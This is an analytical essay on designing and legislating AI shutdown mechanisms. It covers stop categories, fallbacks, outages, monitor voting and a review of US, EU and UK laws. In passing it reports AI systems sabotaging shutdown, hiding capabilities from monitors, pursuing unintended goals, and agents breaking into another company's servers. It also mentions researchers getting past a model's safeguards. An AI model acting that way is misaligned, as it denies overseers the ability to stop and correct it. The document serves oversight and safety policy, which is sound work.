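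Designers choose between stop categories by assessing the machine's risks, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. The safety instructions in Schneider Electric's *Definitions* require owners to keep people out of the area while a machine coasts down. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, says operators may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger but should keep category 2 for changing the machine's operating mode.

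An AI agent's equivalent of power is its ability to act, which depends on the model's answers and on the agent's passwords and tools. Blocking all of these at once is a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, an ordinary program finishes or reverses the agent's current task, and then the deployer revokes the passwords. Pausing an agent while its bank login still works is a category 2 stop, which would be fine for a software update but not for suspected fraud.

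### Safe states for three products

For a **chatbot** that only answers questions, category 0 is nearly always safe. The main exception is an answer that stops partway. Someone who asks how much paracetamol a child can take might see the dose but not the warning after it, so the product should remove an unfinished answer or clearly mark it as incomplete. In the safe state, no new answers appear, the user knows why, and they can still read the earlier conversation. If people in distress use the chatbot, they also need to be able to reach a person when the model is unavailable.

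Suppose a coding agent is renaming a column in an online shop's customer database. It has changed the database but not yet the program that reads it, so if the model stops now, customers can't log in. If the agent was working on a separate copy, the shop can delete the copy. On the live system, the shop needs a category 1 stop, in which an ordinary program reverses the change before the agent loses its access. Someone has to write and test that program before the agent starts, since the stopped model can't help. The reversal also needs a time limit, perhaps two minutes, after which the agent loses its access even if the reversal isn't finished. In the safe state, the shop works, the agent has no access, and any machines it rented are switched off.

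An agent at an electricity company might decide which power lines to take out of service for repair and which crews to send. If the model stops at 2 p.m., crews are already at work and the evening peak in demand is coming. The product should freeze the last schedule that a person approved, accept no new orders from the agent, and hand control to human dispatchers. Any line under repair should stay switched off until its crew reports that everyone is clear of it. The rest of the scheduling system should keep running, because without it dispatchers would lose the list of who is working where.

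The electricity company can't rely on the frozen schedule for long. It may be good enough until the evening, but a storm overnight would make it useless. The specification therefore has to state how long the schedule can stay frozen and how many dispatchers must be on call. As the agent keeps doing the job well, fewer people will remember how to do it by hand.

GitHub adopted a similar "freeze" rule for its own network after an outage on July 19, 2026. Automated software had misread incomplete data and reconfigured the system that GitHub's computers use to find one another. According to its July availability report (GitHub, 2026), the company now rejects incomplete data and keeps the last configuration known to work.

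### Stopping less than everything

A developer may be able to deal with a danger without stopping the whole model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of restriction that a developer can combine:

- **Users:** block particular people or groups, or serve only an approved list.
- **Frequency:** limit the number of requests, users or applications.
- **Capabilities:** filter dangerous answers, shorten the text that the model can handle at once, or stop it from setting its own sub-goals.
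- **Uses:** ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as web browsing.
- **Shutdown:** withdraw the model, power off its machines, destroy it, or keep it offline until an independent review approves its return.

They drew much of this list from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues and turned it into an emergency plan, with triggers, named decision-makers and fallbacks for customers.

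Whether a developer should exempt approved customers from a limit or shutdown depends on the danger, as two invented scenarios show. In one, people misuse agents built on a model to destabilise a government and steal trade secrets. For several months, the developer limits requests per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers get past a model's filters faster than its developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping approved customers connected, but stops the model for everyone because the attackers could break into those accounts. Exempting a hospital protects it from losing its model, but also makes its login more valuable to a thief.

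O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may need the deployer to check customers' identities and share data about them in order to restrict one user of the deployer's product. Restricting particular uses is also hard, because the developer may not be able to tell from a request to summarise a document that a power station depends on the summary.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo suspended freeway rides but kept its other rides running. On November 5, three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended freeway rides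 the same day in all five areas that offered them, including three outside California.

Waymo continued its city rides, at more than half a million a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It also kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

This restriction was easy to define because a map shows which roads are freeways. But the hazard may not be limited to freeways. City streets also have construction zones and police cars, and much the same software presumably drives on them, although a mistake at low speed usually does less damage.

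Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents on May 18, made corrections, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. About three months later, its cars were entering construction zones again. California's new restriction lasts until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work, which is a better condition for restarting than the company's assurance that it has made them.

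The pause may also put passengers at greater risk if they switch to human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles, but that figure isn't specific to freeways. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions.

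### Do companies hesitate to withdraw a popular model?

O'Brien and colleagues warned that developers would become less willing to restrict a model as more customers came to depend on it. They gave two examples of quick withdrawals: Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many products to rely on it.

Claude Fable 5 was also three days old when Anthropic suspended it, so that case is a weak test of the warning. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, is a better one. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes how users campaigned to keep it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but let business and education customers keep it inside their customised chatbots for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.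 The company was willing to disappoint attached users, but it gave customers who had built something on the model more time.

Planned retirements don't suggest growing reluctance either. Anthropic retired eight models in 2026. In 2024, it promised at least six months' notice for all but its oldest models, but it now promises at least 60 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* and Microsoft's guide to model retirements set out different terms.

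| Company | Normal minimum notice | Faster retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | No exception in its retirement policy |
| OpenAI | Six months; three months for specialised versions; sometimes about two weeks for previews | Allowed for safety or compliance, with as much notice as reasonably possible |
| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 days for previews | Allowed for security or compliance problems |
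| AWS, for models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026 | Six months for most models; 45 days for others | At least one OpenAI model follows OpenAI's exceptions |

A planned retirement costs the developer little if customers move to its newer model. A sudden withdrawal might send them to a competitor, which is what O'Brien and colleagues worried about. No developer in these cases voluntarily made a sudden withdrawal of a model that people had relied on for a year.

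O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts include exceptions to uptime promises, so that a company doesn't feel pressure to restart a dangerous model. The safety exceptions in OpenAI's and Microsoft's retirement terms serve a similar purpose.

### When Copilot lost a model

GitHub's Copilot offers models from several companies, and in July and August 2026 some of them failed for an hour or more. These outages were accidental, but users had to choose between waiting and switching to another model, as they would in a deliberate shutdown.

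| Start and end (UTC) | What failed | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 16, 17:33–22:04 | Fable 5 | 1.4% on average, 30.85% at peak |
| July 29, 19:45–21:51 | Fable 5 | 21% at peak |
| July 30, about 09:07–10:12 | Fable 5 | None |
| August 1, about 18:03–18:44 | Fable 5 | None |
| August 10, 19:48–20:49 | The list of available models | None |
| August 27, 10:04–12:12 | Kimi K3 | More than half at peak |

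On July 16, users could avoid the errors by choosing another model or "Auto", a setting that lets Copilot choose for them. But GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) lists the first public notice at 21:05, three and a half hours after the errors began. Until then, users had to work out for themselves that the model was the problem, so an automatic switch to another model would have helped most in those hours.

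The July 29 failure affected only 0.006% of all Copilot requests on average, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026). Fable 5 probably handled a small share of the traffic, so the other models had little extra to handle. Losing the most popular model would be a much harder test. GitHub's notices for the two shorter incidents, *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) and a second *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026), give the times of GitHub's posts but no failure rates.

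On August 10, the fallback itself caused errors. GitHub had changed how it published data about its models, and its systems couldn't read the new version, so they fell back to a short default list that sometimes contained only one model. GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot for access to some models* (2026) explains that requests for any model missing from the list failed, although the models were working. Keeping the last working list, as GitHub had decided to do with its network settings, would probably have been better.

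During the Kimi K3 incident, "Auto" again sent requests elsewhere, according to GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026). A web-search tool that GitHub offers to agents had nowhere else to send searches. When the company supplying its results had trouble on the morning of July 16, 42% of searches failed on average and 82% at the peak. GitHub is adding a way to report search as unavailable when failures persist. Agents should then avoid repeating requests that are likely to fail, though they still won't get search results.

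### Choosing a substitute

An older model from the same developer is usually the easiest substitute, as Opus 4.8 was for Fable 5 in June, but it is also the most likely to share the fault. If a model follows instructions planted in invoices, its predecessor may well do the same. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore sometimes withdraw earlier versions too. A rival's model is safer, but the deployer should still test it for the problem that caused the shutdown. The payments agent can stay off during the test.

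The substitute may also **lack capacity**. Suppose three similar models each run at 70% of capacity. If one stops and its users divide evenly between the other two, each of those has to handle 105%. To avoid this, all three would need to run below 67% before the shutdown. Retries add to the load. If every product retries a failed request three times, a model that is rejecting everything receives four times its normal traffic.

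GitHub had both problems in August, though not with AI models. On August 6, a routine update briefly reduced capacity at one site, and the traffic that moved to other sites overloaded them. The incident lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes. On August 17, a fault in software that retried failed requests multiplied the traffic to an internal login service and slowed its recovery. GitHub had to bring the traffic back gradually, and a developer restarting a popular model should expect to do the same.

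A substitute that has enough capacity may still behave differently. news.baeke.info (2026), summarising Microsoft's advice on changing models, notes that a replacement can drop fields from its output or use tools in a different order without changing error rates. If the missing field was the instruction to hold a transfer, the payments program might send the money. Other differences are easier to notice. Several newer Claude models return an error if a request includes certain settings that older ones accepted, so a product that switches to one automatically could fail on every request.

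Some customers get a new model without doing anything. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on March 31, 2026, it automatically moved customers on its standard service to GPT-5.1. Customers with reserved capacity have to switch models themselves and make sure they have enough capacity for the replacement. A deployer needs to know in advance whether it will be upgraded automatically, because the upgrade could bypass its tests.

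A backup model can also become unavailable while nobody is using it. On Bedrock, existing customers may lose access to a model awaiting retirement if they haven't used it for 15 days. A company that chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its backup lost access to it on Anthropic's own service on November 30. Sending the backup about 1% of ordinary requests every day would keep access active and reveal changes in the model's behaviour.

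Planned interruptions are another useful test. Before retiring GitHub Models, a service that gave developers access to many models, GitHub (2026) scheduled short outages on July 16 and 23. Customers could use them to find forgotten programs that still depended on the service before it closed for good on July 30.

The substitute can also be ordinary software or a human operator, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest for safety-critical customers. They want contracts to require such fallback plans. The AI Kill Switch Act also has a backup provision. In some cases, such as a decision to launch nuclear weapons, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be wiser to limit the model's role from the start than to rely on a fallback. For the payments agent, the best fallback may be a clerk who pays the urgent invoices and leaves the rest until the next day.

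### False alarms and voting

The shutdown mechanism itself can cause a spurious trip. Late on July 19, a security certificate expired in a GitHub system that checks whether the machines running customers' automated jobs have recent enough software. GitHub had generated a replacement but had not installed it. For nearly five hours, jobs started late or failed, and 79% of those on GitHub's larger machines waited more than five minutes. A lease on an AI model could fail in the same way if its renewal were ready but never reached the machine.

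False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. O'Brien and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which staff start to assume that each new alert is probably false. Suppose a real danger arises once a year, and a monitor catches nine in ten such dangers but also gives a false alarm on 1% of days. It would give 3.65 false alarms a year, so only about 20% of its alarms would be real. If it gave a false alarm on 10% of days, only about 2% would be real, and ignoring an alarm would usually seem like the right decision.

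Staff may eventually switch off the automatic shutdown, especially when an interruption would be most expensive. Switching it off for the three busiest weeks of the year adds nearly 0.06 to the shutdown's probability of failure on demand (PFD), assuming dangers are equally likely all year. A safer bypass would expire after a few hours and notify someone outside the team.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having several monitors vote. In the table, each monitor independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day and a 10% chance of missing any danger.

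| Shutdown rule | False shutdowns | Dangers missed | Share of shutdowns that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 3.7 a year | 10% | 20% |
| Either of two monitors | 7.3 a year | 1% | 12% |
| Both of two monitors | One in 27 years | 19% | 96% |
| Any two of three monitors | One in 9 years | 2.8% | 90% |

Two-out-of-three voting is better than a single monitor in every column, as it was for the keyholders who approve a worldwide stop. If either of two monitors can trigger the shutdown alone, they miss fewer dangers than a single monitor would but stop the product needlessly about twice as often.

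If 10% of each monitor's false alarms come from a cause that affects all three, such as an unusual but harmless surge in traffic, two-out-of-three voting produces a false shutdown about every two years instead of every nine. Three copies of one AI classifier would probably share far more than 10% of their false alarms. For the payments agent, the deployer could combine a check against the supplier register, the bank's own fraud detection and the developer's monitoring. The votes also have to arrive in time, which may rule out the slowest monitor when the agent can make instant payments.

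How many false shutdowns to accept depends on what they cost. Stopping a model disrupts its customers whether the danger is real or not. If the disruption costs C, a real danger would cause harm H, and stopping would prevent all of it, then a stop is worthwhile on average when:

probability that the danger is real > C ÷ H

Suppose stopping a model costs $2 million and the harm it might cause would cost $50 million. The developer should then stop the model if the danger has more than a 4% chance of being real, even though up to 24 of every 25 stops would be unnecessary. Customers would be unlikely to tolerate that many, and some would look for ways around the shutdown. A good fallback that cuts the cost of a stop to $200,000 lowers the threshold to 0.4% and gives customers much less reason to evade the shutdown after each false alarm.

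These calculations are least reliable when lives are at stake either way. Stopping a hospital's model may delay treatment, while leaving it on may let a dangerous error reach more patients, and the developer usually can't estimate how many patients either choice would harm. Milder restrictions can help while the developer finds out. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for measures such as filtering answers and a high one for shutdown. The hospital could, for example, keep using the model to draft letters while its doctors stop using it to choose doses.

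## What do laws and bills require, and what do they leave out?

No US federal law requires AI companies to be able to shut down their models. California's legislature passed such a rule in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Congress received a bill in July 2026, and California published plans for a new rule in November. The European Union has had a law on stopping AI systems since 2024, though not all of it applies yet.

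An engineer who specifies shutdowns for fuel tanks would check each text for seven things: what has to stop, what safe state it must reach, how quickly it must get there, whether the duty extends to other companies' machines, how separate the shutdown is from what it stops, how often it must be tested, and how often it may fail. None of these texts sets a maximum failure rate.

### California's vetoed rule

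SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill would have required developers to have a shutdown capability, among other things, before training began.

The bill required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", a term it did not define. The duty covered only what the developer controlled. This limit addressed a complaint from supporters of open models, who did not want developers to be responsible for files they could not take back. It also excluded most of the hard cases. It would arguably have exempted Claude on Amazon Bedrock and would certainly have exempted Claude in a classified network.

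Under the bill, a company that rented a customer enough computing power to train such a model would also have needed the ability to shut down whatever the customer was training or running on it. A cloud company could then have shut down a developer's rented machines itself. This requirement fits Bedrock less well, because customers there send requests to a model that AWS runs, and few of them rent nearly enough computing power to train one.

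SB 1047 was better than its successors on one point, because it required developers to describe in advance the conditions in which they would order a full shutdown. These conditions were a kind of trip point, though developers could choose them. The bill also required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure and to hire outside auditors every year, but it did not require anyone to test the shutdown.

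Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out expensive models regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. His objection is partly right for shutdown requirements. The harm depends on the product, but a fault in a popular model can affect thousands of products at once.

### A law that leaves shutdown out

Newsom then commissioned a report from AI experts. It recommended keeping SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*.

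The next bill, SB 53, replaced duties with disclosure requirements. A 2025 draft would have made large developers publish whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled. A company without that ability could have complied by saying so. The final version, the California Legislature's SB 53 (2025), omits this requirement. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The response may include a shutdown, but the law doesn't require one.

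SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm from the payments agent that a fraudster tricked would fall far below either threshold. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California, but the Legislature exempted those reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders could not use them to estimate how often shutdowns are needed or fail.

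Disclosure requirements are also more common elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same few measures in state and foreign laws, including writing a safety framework, publishing it and assessing risks.

### Four abilities that a company must keep

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran went back to a direct duty. Lieu published the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in a copy dated July 13, and the U.S. House of Representatives recorded its introduction as H.R. 9917 ten days later. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment. Under that rule, each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to:

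1. stop inference
2. end users' access
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
4. shut the system down

The bill doesn't define "shut down" or explain how the fourth ability differs from the first. Shutting down could mean deleting the copies that are ready to run, switching off the machines, or just stopping inference for longer. None of the four abilities clearly covers work that an agent has already started, such as the transfers queued at the bank.

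The third ability is the most useful for avoiding a repeat of June 2026, because a developer can see accounts and patterns of use, but not nationalities. However, the risks that would justify a suspension include a breach of the company's own terms of service, which is a strange thing for a government department to judge.

The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated response to evidence of a credible risk. The measures range from slowing the model down or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending it or shutting it down. They also include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the term that O'Brien, Ee and Williams used in 2023 for their list of restrictions. The department would only have to consider requiring these measures, so it could decide against backups and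 still comply.

### Who has to comply?

The bill applies to a company that meets three conditions. It must operate a covered AI system or a system that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

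Whether a company has a shutdown duty depends on operating and selling, so large hosts and deployers can be covered as well as developers. Sponsors and reporters usually describe the requirement as a duty on developers.

| Company | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for Claude on its own API | Yes | It runs the model, sells access and easily passes the revenue test |
| AWS, for Claude on Bedrock | Probably | It runs the model and sells access, but does not publish its revenue from Claude |
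| GitHub, for Copilot | Possibly | Copilot incorporates covered models, and revenue at its parent, Microsoft, counts too |
| A business that uses an agent to pay suppliers | No | It does not offer the model to anyone else |
| A developer that only publishes weights | Probably not | A download may not count as a hosted service, and free files bring in little revenue |

Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, thinks the revenue test should reassure ordinary deployers. She is right, but the test also leaves out the only company that can cancel the queued transfers.

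Covering both Anthropic and AWS would improve on SB 1047, because each could then be responsible for the copies it runs. But this bill requires a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", and Claude on Bedrock could count as either company's technology. If it counts as Anthropic's, Anthropic needs a technical ability that it currently lacks, and AWS would have to give it access. A contract that obliges AWS to stop the model on request might not be enough, since the bill requires a *technical* capability. The same reading would also require a remote switch in the Pentagon's classified networks.

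The revenue test also has a gap. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a single system, Fable 5 would be exempt until January 2027, and many models last barely longer than such an exemption. The drafters presumably meant revenue from all of a company's covered systems. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year. Those updates could also change the $500 million and $100 million figures in the text. In making them, the department must consider the cost to small businesses, what the systems can do and how developers release their weights.

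### What would trigger an order?

Homeland Security could order a company to act once it had determined, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million
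- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Only the second has a threshold for harm. Read literally, the fourth would cover the payments agent, since neither the developer nor the deployer meant it to send money to a fraudster. It would also cover a coding agent that deleted the wrong folder while pursuing a goal of its own. With a definition this broad, companies would have to report many small failures, and the threshold of ten deaths would hardly matter.

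The trigger is also too narrow, because the department could order a shutdown only after an incident had occurred, though a very small one would be enough. Suppose researchers show that a model can help people attack power stations, but nobody has yet done so. The department could use a graduated response to that risk, if it adopted one, but it could not order a shutdown.

The two events that Rep. Ted Lieu's office cited as reasons for the bill show both problems. The office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses the Hugging Face break-in and the awkward use of an export law against Anthropic's models.

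The break-in may not count as an incident under the bill, which covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses). OpenAI's agents began inside such a test, using a model the company had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's servers have clearly left one. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exception still applies. A model that a company uses only internally may also fall outside the bill, because the duties apply to technology offered to others.

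The bill fits the June shutdown even less well. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and neither side has described an attack that used it. Their demonstration was a test, though one could argue that a model with disabled safeguards is pursuing an attacker's goal rather than its developer's. Even with this bill in force, the government would probably still have needed the export rules.

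### From the order to the appeal

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable." The bill doesn't specify a number of hours or set a separate deadline for the stop itself, so the only time limit on stopping comes from the duty to confirm.

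Notifying users is the most valuable of the three for embedded models, because the payments company can cancel its queued transfers only if somebody warns it in time. However, the notice only has to cover the order and how it might affect the recipient, not what the model may have been doing wrong. On Bedrock, AWS holds the usage logs, so a notice from Anthropic alone could miss most of the people who need it.

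After the company confirms the shutdown, the department would have to verify it by audit, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic work. This provision is sound, given that Anthropic announced Fable 5's suspension in June more than an hour before one customer lost access. The department could also subpoena documents, perhaps including a cloud company's logs. But the check comes after an emergency, so if a shutdown script omits a region, the department would learn this from the audit only after the script had failed.

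The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it didn't respond, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The bill has no expiration provision for orders and doesn't specify what a company must fix before it can restart its model. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, proposes roughly the opposite: the government would carry the burden of proof, restrictions would need an independently validated finding and a written decision, and orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines. This would protect companies from shutdown orders that are forgotten or politically motivated, but a slow review could put a dangerous model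 back online, so the deadlines would need to leave time for real testing.

Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company earning $500 million a year from its models would take in about $1.4 million a day, less than either maximum fine. One earning $50 billion would take in $137 million a day and could afford to keep its model running for a week while it argued its case. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction. An injunction would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

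A minor violation, or one caused by a technical defect, would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. Companies would then have less reason to make their shutdown drills easy, because a company that found a login that no longer worked could repair it in that time without penalty. But the company could also claim the 30 days if the same login caused a real shutdown to fail.

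### Ninety days to write the numbers

The bill does not set a test interval, a response time in hours, or an acceptable failure rate. It also does not require the shutdown mechanism to be separate from the model's software or from the people who profit from leaving the model on.

The bill doesn't instruct the department to set any numbers, so the rule could repeat the four abilities word for word and comply. There is still a case for leaving the details to a rule, because technology changes faster than Congress does and the department would have to renew its rule every year. A chatbot also needs different numbers from an agent that schedules repairs to power lines. The binding rule is due after 90 days, but the department's voluntary standards for how to shut a system down are due after 180, so companies would have to have the switch three months before they received advice on building it.

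Outsiders would also find it hard to judge how well the rule worked, because the bill exempts nonpublic information in companies' submissions from freedom-of-information laws. The exemption is reasonable for security flaws, but it would hide how many shutdowns had failed.

### Brakes without a stopping distance

Lieu argues that AI now takes actions as well as answering questions, and that no law guarantees anyone can stop it. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. However, a question about shutdown capability doesn't cover mistaken shutdowns, such as one that cuts off a hospital's software. The office also says the bill would give the government the clear authority and process it lacked in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising Alan Rozenshtein's analysis of the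 export order, similarly stresses that officials had enormous power and no coherent standard for using it.

Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, supports the bill, saying "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. He may well be right, since some customers already ask for stop clauses in their contracts. But the law on car brakes is much more specific than this bill. The US standard for passenger cars includes a test in which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour must stop within 70 metres.

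Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what must be shut off and when that is justified. The first objection is the weakest for H.R. 9917, which names the official who decides, the officials who must be consulted and the court that hears the appeal. The bill is clear on this point, though one can dislike its choice, particularly after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The other two objections are well founded, because the bill doesn't define "shut down" and its conditions for ordering one could cover a deleted folder as well as a disaster.

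Other critics oppose the switch itself. An article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that guaranteed government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when it would otherwise lapse. If it does, he could reintroduce it from a stronger position, since House Democrats will have a majority and have elected him chair of their caucus.

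Two other federal proposals overlap with it. One is a SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released in outline on November 19. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such phrases call for judgment rather than measurement. Engineers would want a threshold for shutdown that two people would apply the same way to the same evidence, and no proposal has one yet.

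The second is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't include shutdown, so a state might have been able to require a shutdown switch but not an independent check that it worked. According to Trahan's November summary, a revised version would let states keep stronger laws, but the revised text has not appeared.

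### California tries again

On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. It gave a state agency 59 days to advise on changes to the law, including a kill switch for frontier models, the most advanced kind, "with the efficacy of the switch verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent organisation. This proposed requirement comes closer to a proof test than anything in the federal bill because someone other than the developer would regularly check whether the switch works, rather than whether it exists.

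The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. Its advisers, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, had to consider whether a kill switch was technically feasible and whether it would help. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story, adds that developers of large systems would have to show they can carry out such a shutdown.

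A demonstration is much better than a written promise, but one success is weak evidence, because a shutdown that fails one time in five will pass a single test 80% of the time. How the state interprets "ongoing" therefore matters a lot. A developer could also demonstrate a shutdown only on its own servers and leave out every cloud company, product and classified network that runs the same model.

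The two accounts differ slightly on the state's power. The governor's office describes an immediate shutdown in an emergency, while CalMatters describes a power for cases in which companies refuse to act. If officials had to ask the company first and wait for a refusal, the state's order would be a backup for slow emergencies, which seems the better use of it.

The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. H.R. 9917 would set it at 15 days. In July, OpenAI's agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers about three days after regaining internet access. In a case like that, even a 48-hour deadline would help only if the company noticed the problem within the first day. The main benefit would be warning other companies whose copies of the model had the same fault.

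California is further along than Congress in setting up independent checkers for AI systems. Newsom signed one law in September to certify organisations that verify AI systems and another to register AI auditors. His order sets deadlines of May 1, 2027, for the certification criteria and December 1, 2027, for the first requirements on auditors. A certified organisation therefore probably could not start testing kill switches before the middle of 2027.

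These organisations may not be very independent at first. Rif Saurous of the AI evaluator METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. The report suggests letting the state assign auditors to companies and revoke an auditor's licence. Assignment would particularly help with shutdown tests, because a developer that picks its own tester can steer the test towards its best-prepared customers.

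Legislators can introduce bills from December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Europe's stop button

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses and for the general-purpose models inside them.

For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the seller to design the system so that a person overseeing it can halt it "in a safe state" using "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". None of the American texts includes a safe-state requirement. The Act doesn't define the term, so the seller has to work out what a safe state would be. For the electricity company's scheduling agent, it could mean keeping a line under repair switched off until the repair crew is clear.

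The stop button also suits embedded models, because the people using the system can press it without asking the model's developer. If they have reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the seller and the regulator. A seller that discovers its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. When a regulator orders such action, it can allow at most 15 working days, a limit that suits faulty physical products better than an AI agent that can log in to a bank account.

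The Act has its own list of high-risk uses, including some in electricity supply, hiring and credit scoring. Using an agent to pay ordinary suppliers probably isn't on it. The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone many of them until at least December 2027. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a European version of the Pentagon dispute.

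The European Commission, through its AI Office, can request that the developer of a general-purpose model such as Claude reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 3% would be $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of fines at the highest daily rate in H.R. 9917.

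These powers apply to a developer, but the developer has no duty to prepare for them. It doesn't have to keep a shutdown tool, practise using it or know where all the copies of its model are. The Act defines a recall of an AI system as an effort to get it back, take it out of service or disable it, but doesn't explain how a developer would do that for weights that other companies hold. For an open model, the Commission could demand a recall that nobody can carry out.

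### Britain and Montana

The UK has no law on the safety of frontier AI. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Another is weak safeguards for "irreversible release", the problem posed by open-weight models. The committee also notes that most of the leading models are developed by American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. British ministers might be able to stop a British data centre from running one of these models, but they could not stop copies abroad that British companies use.

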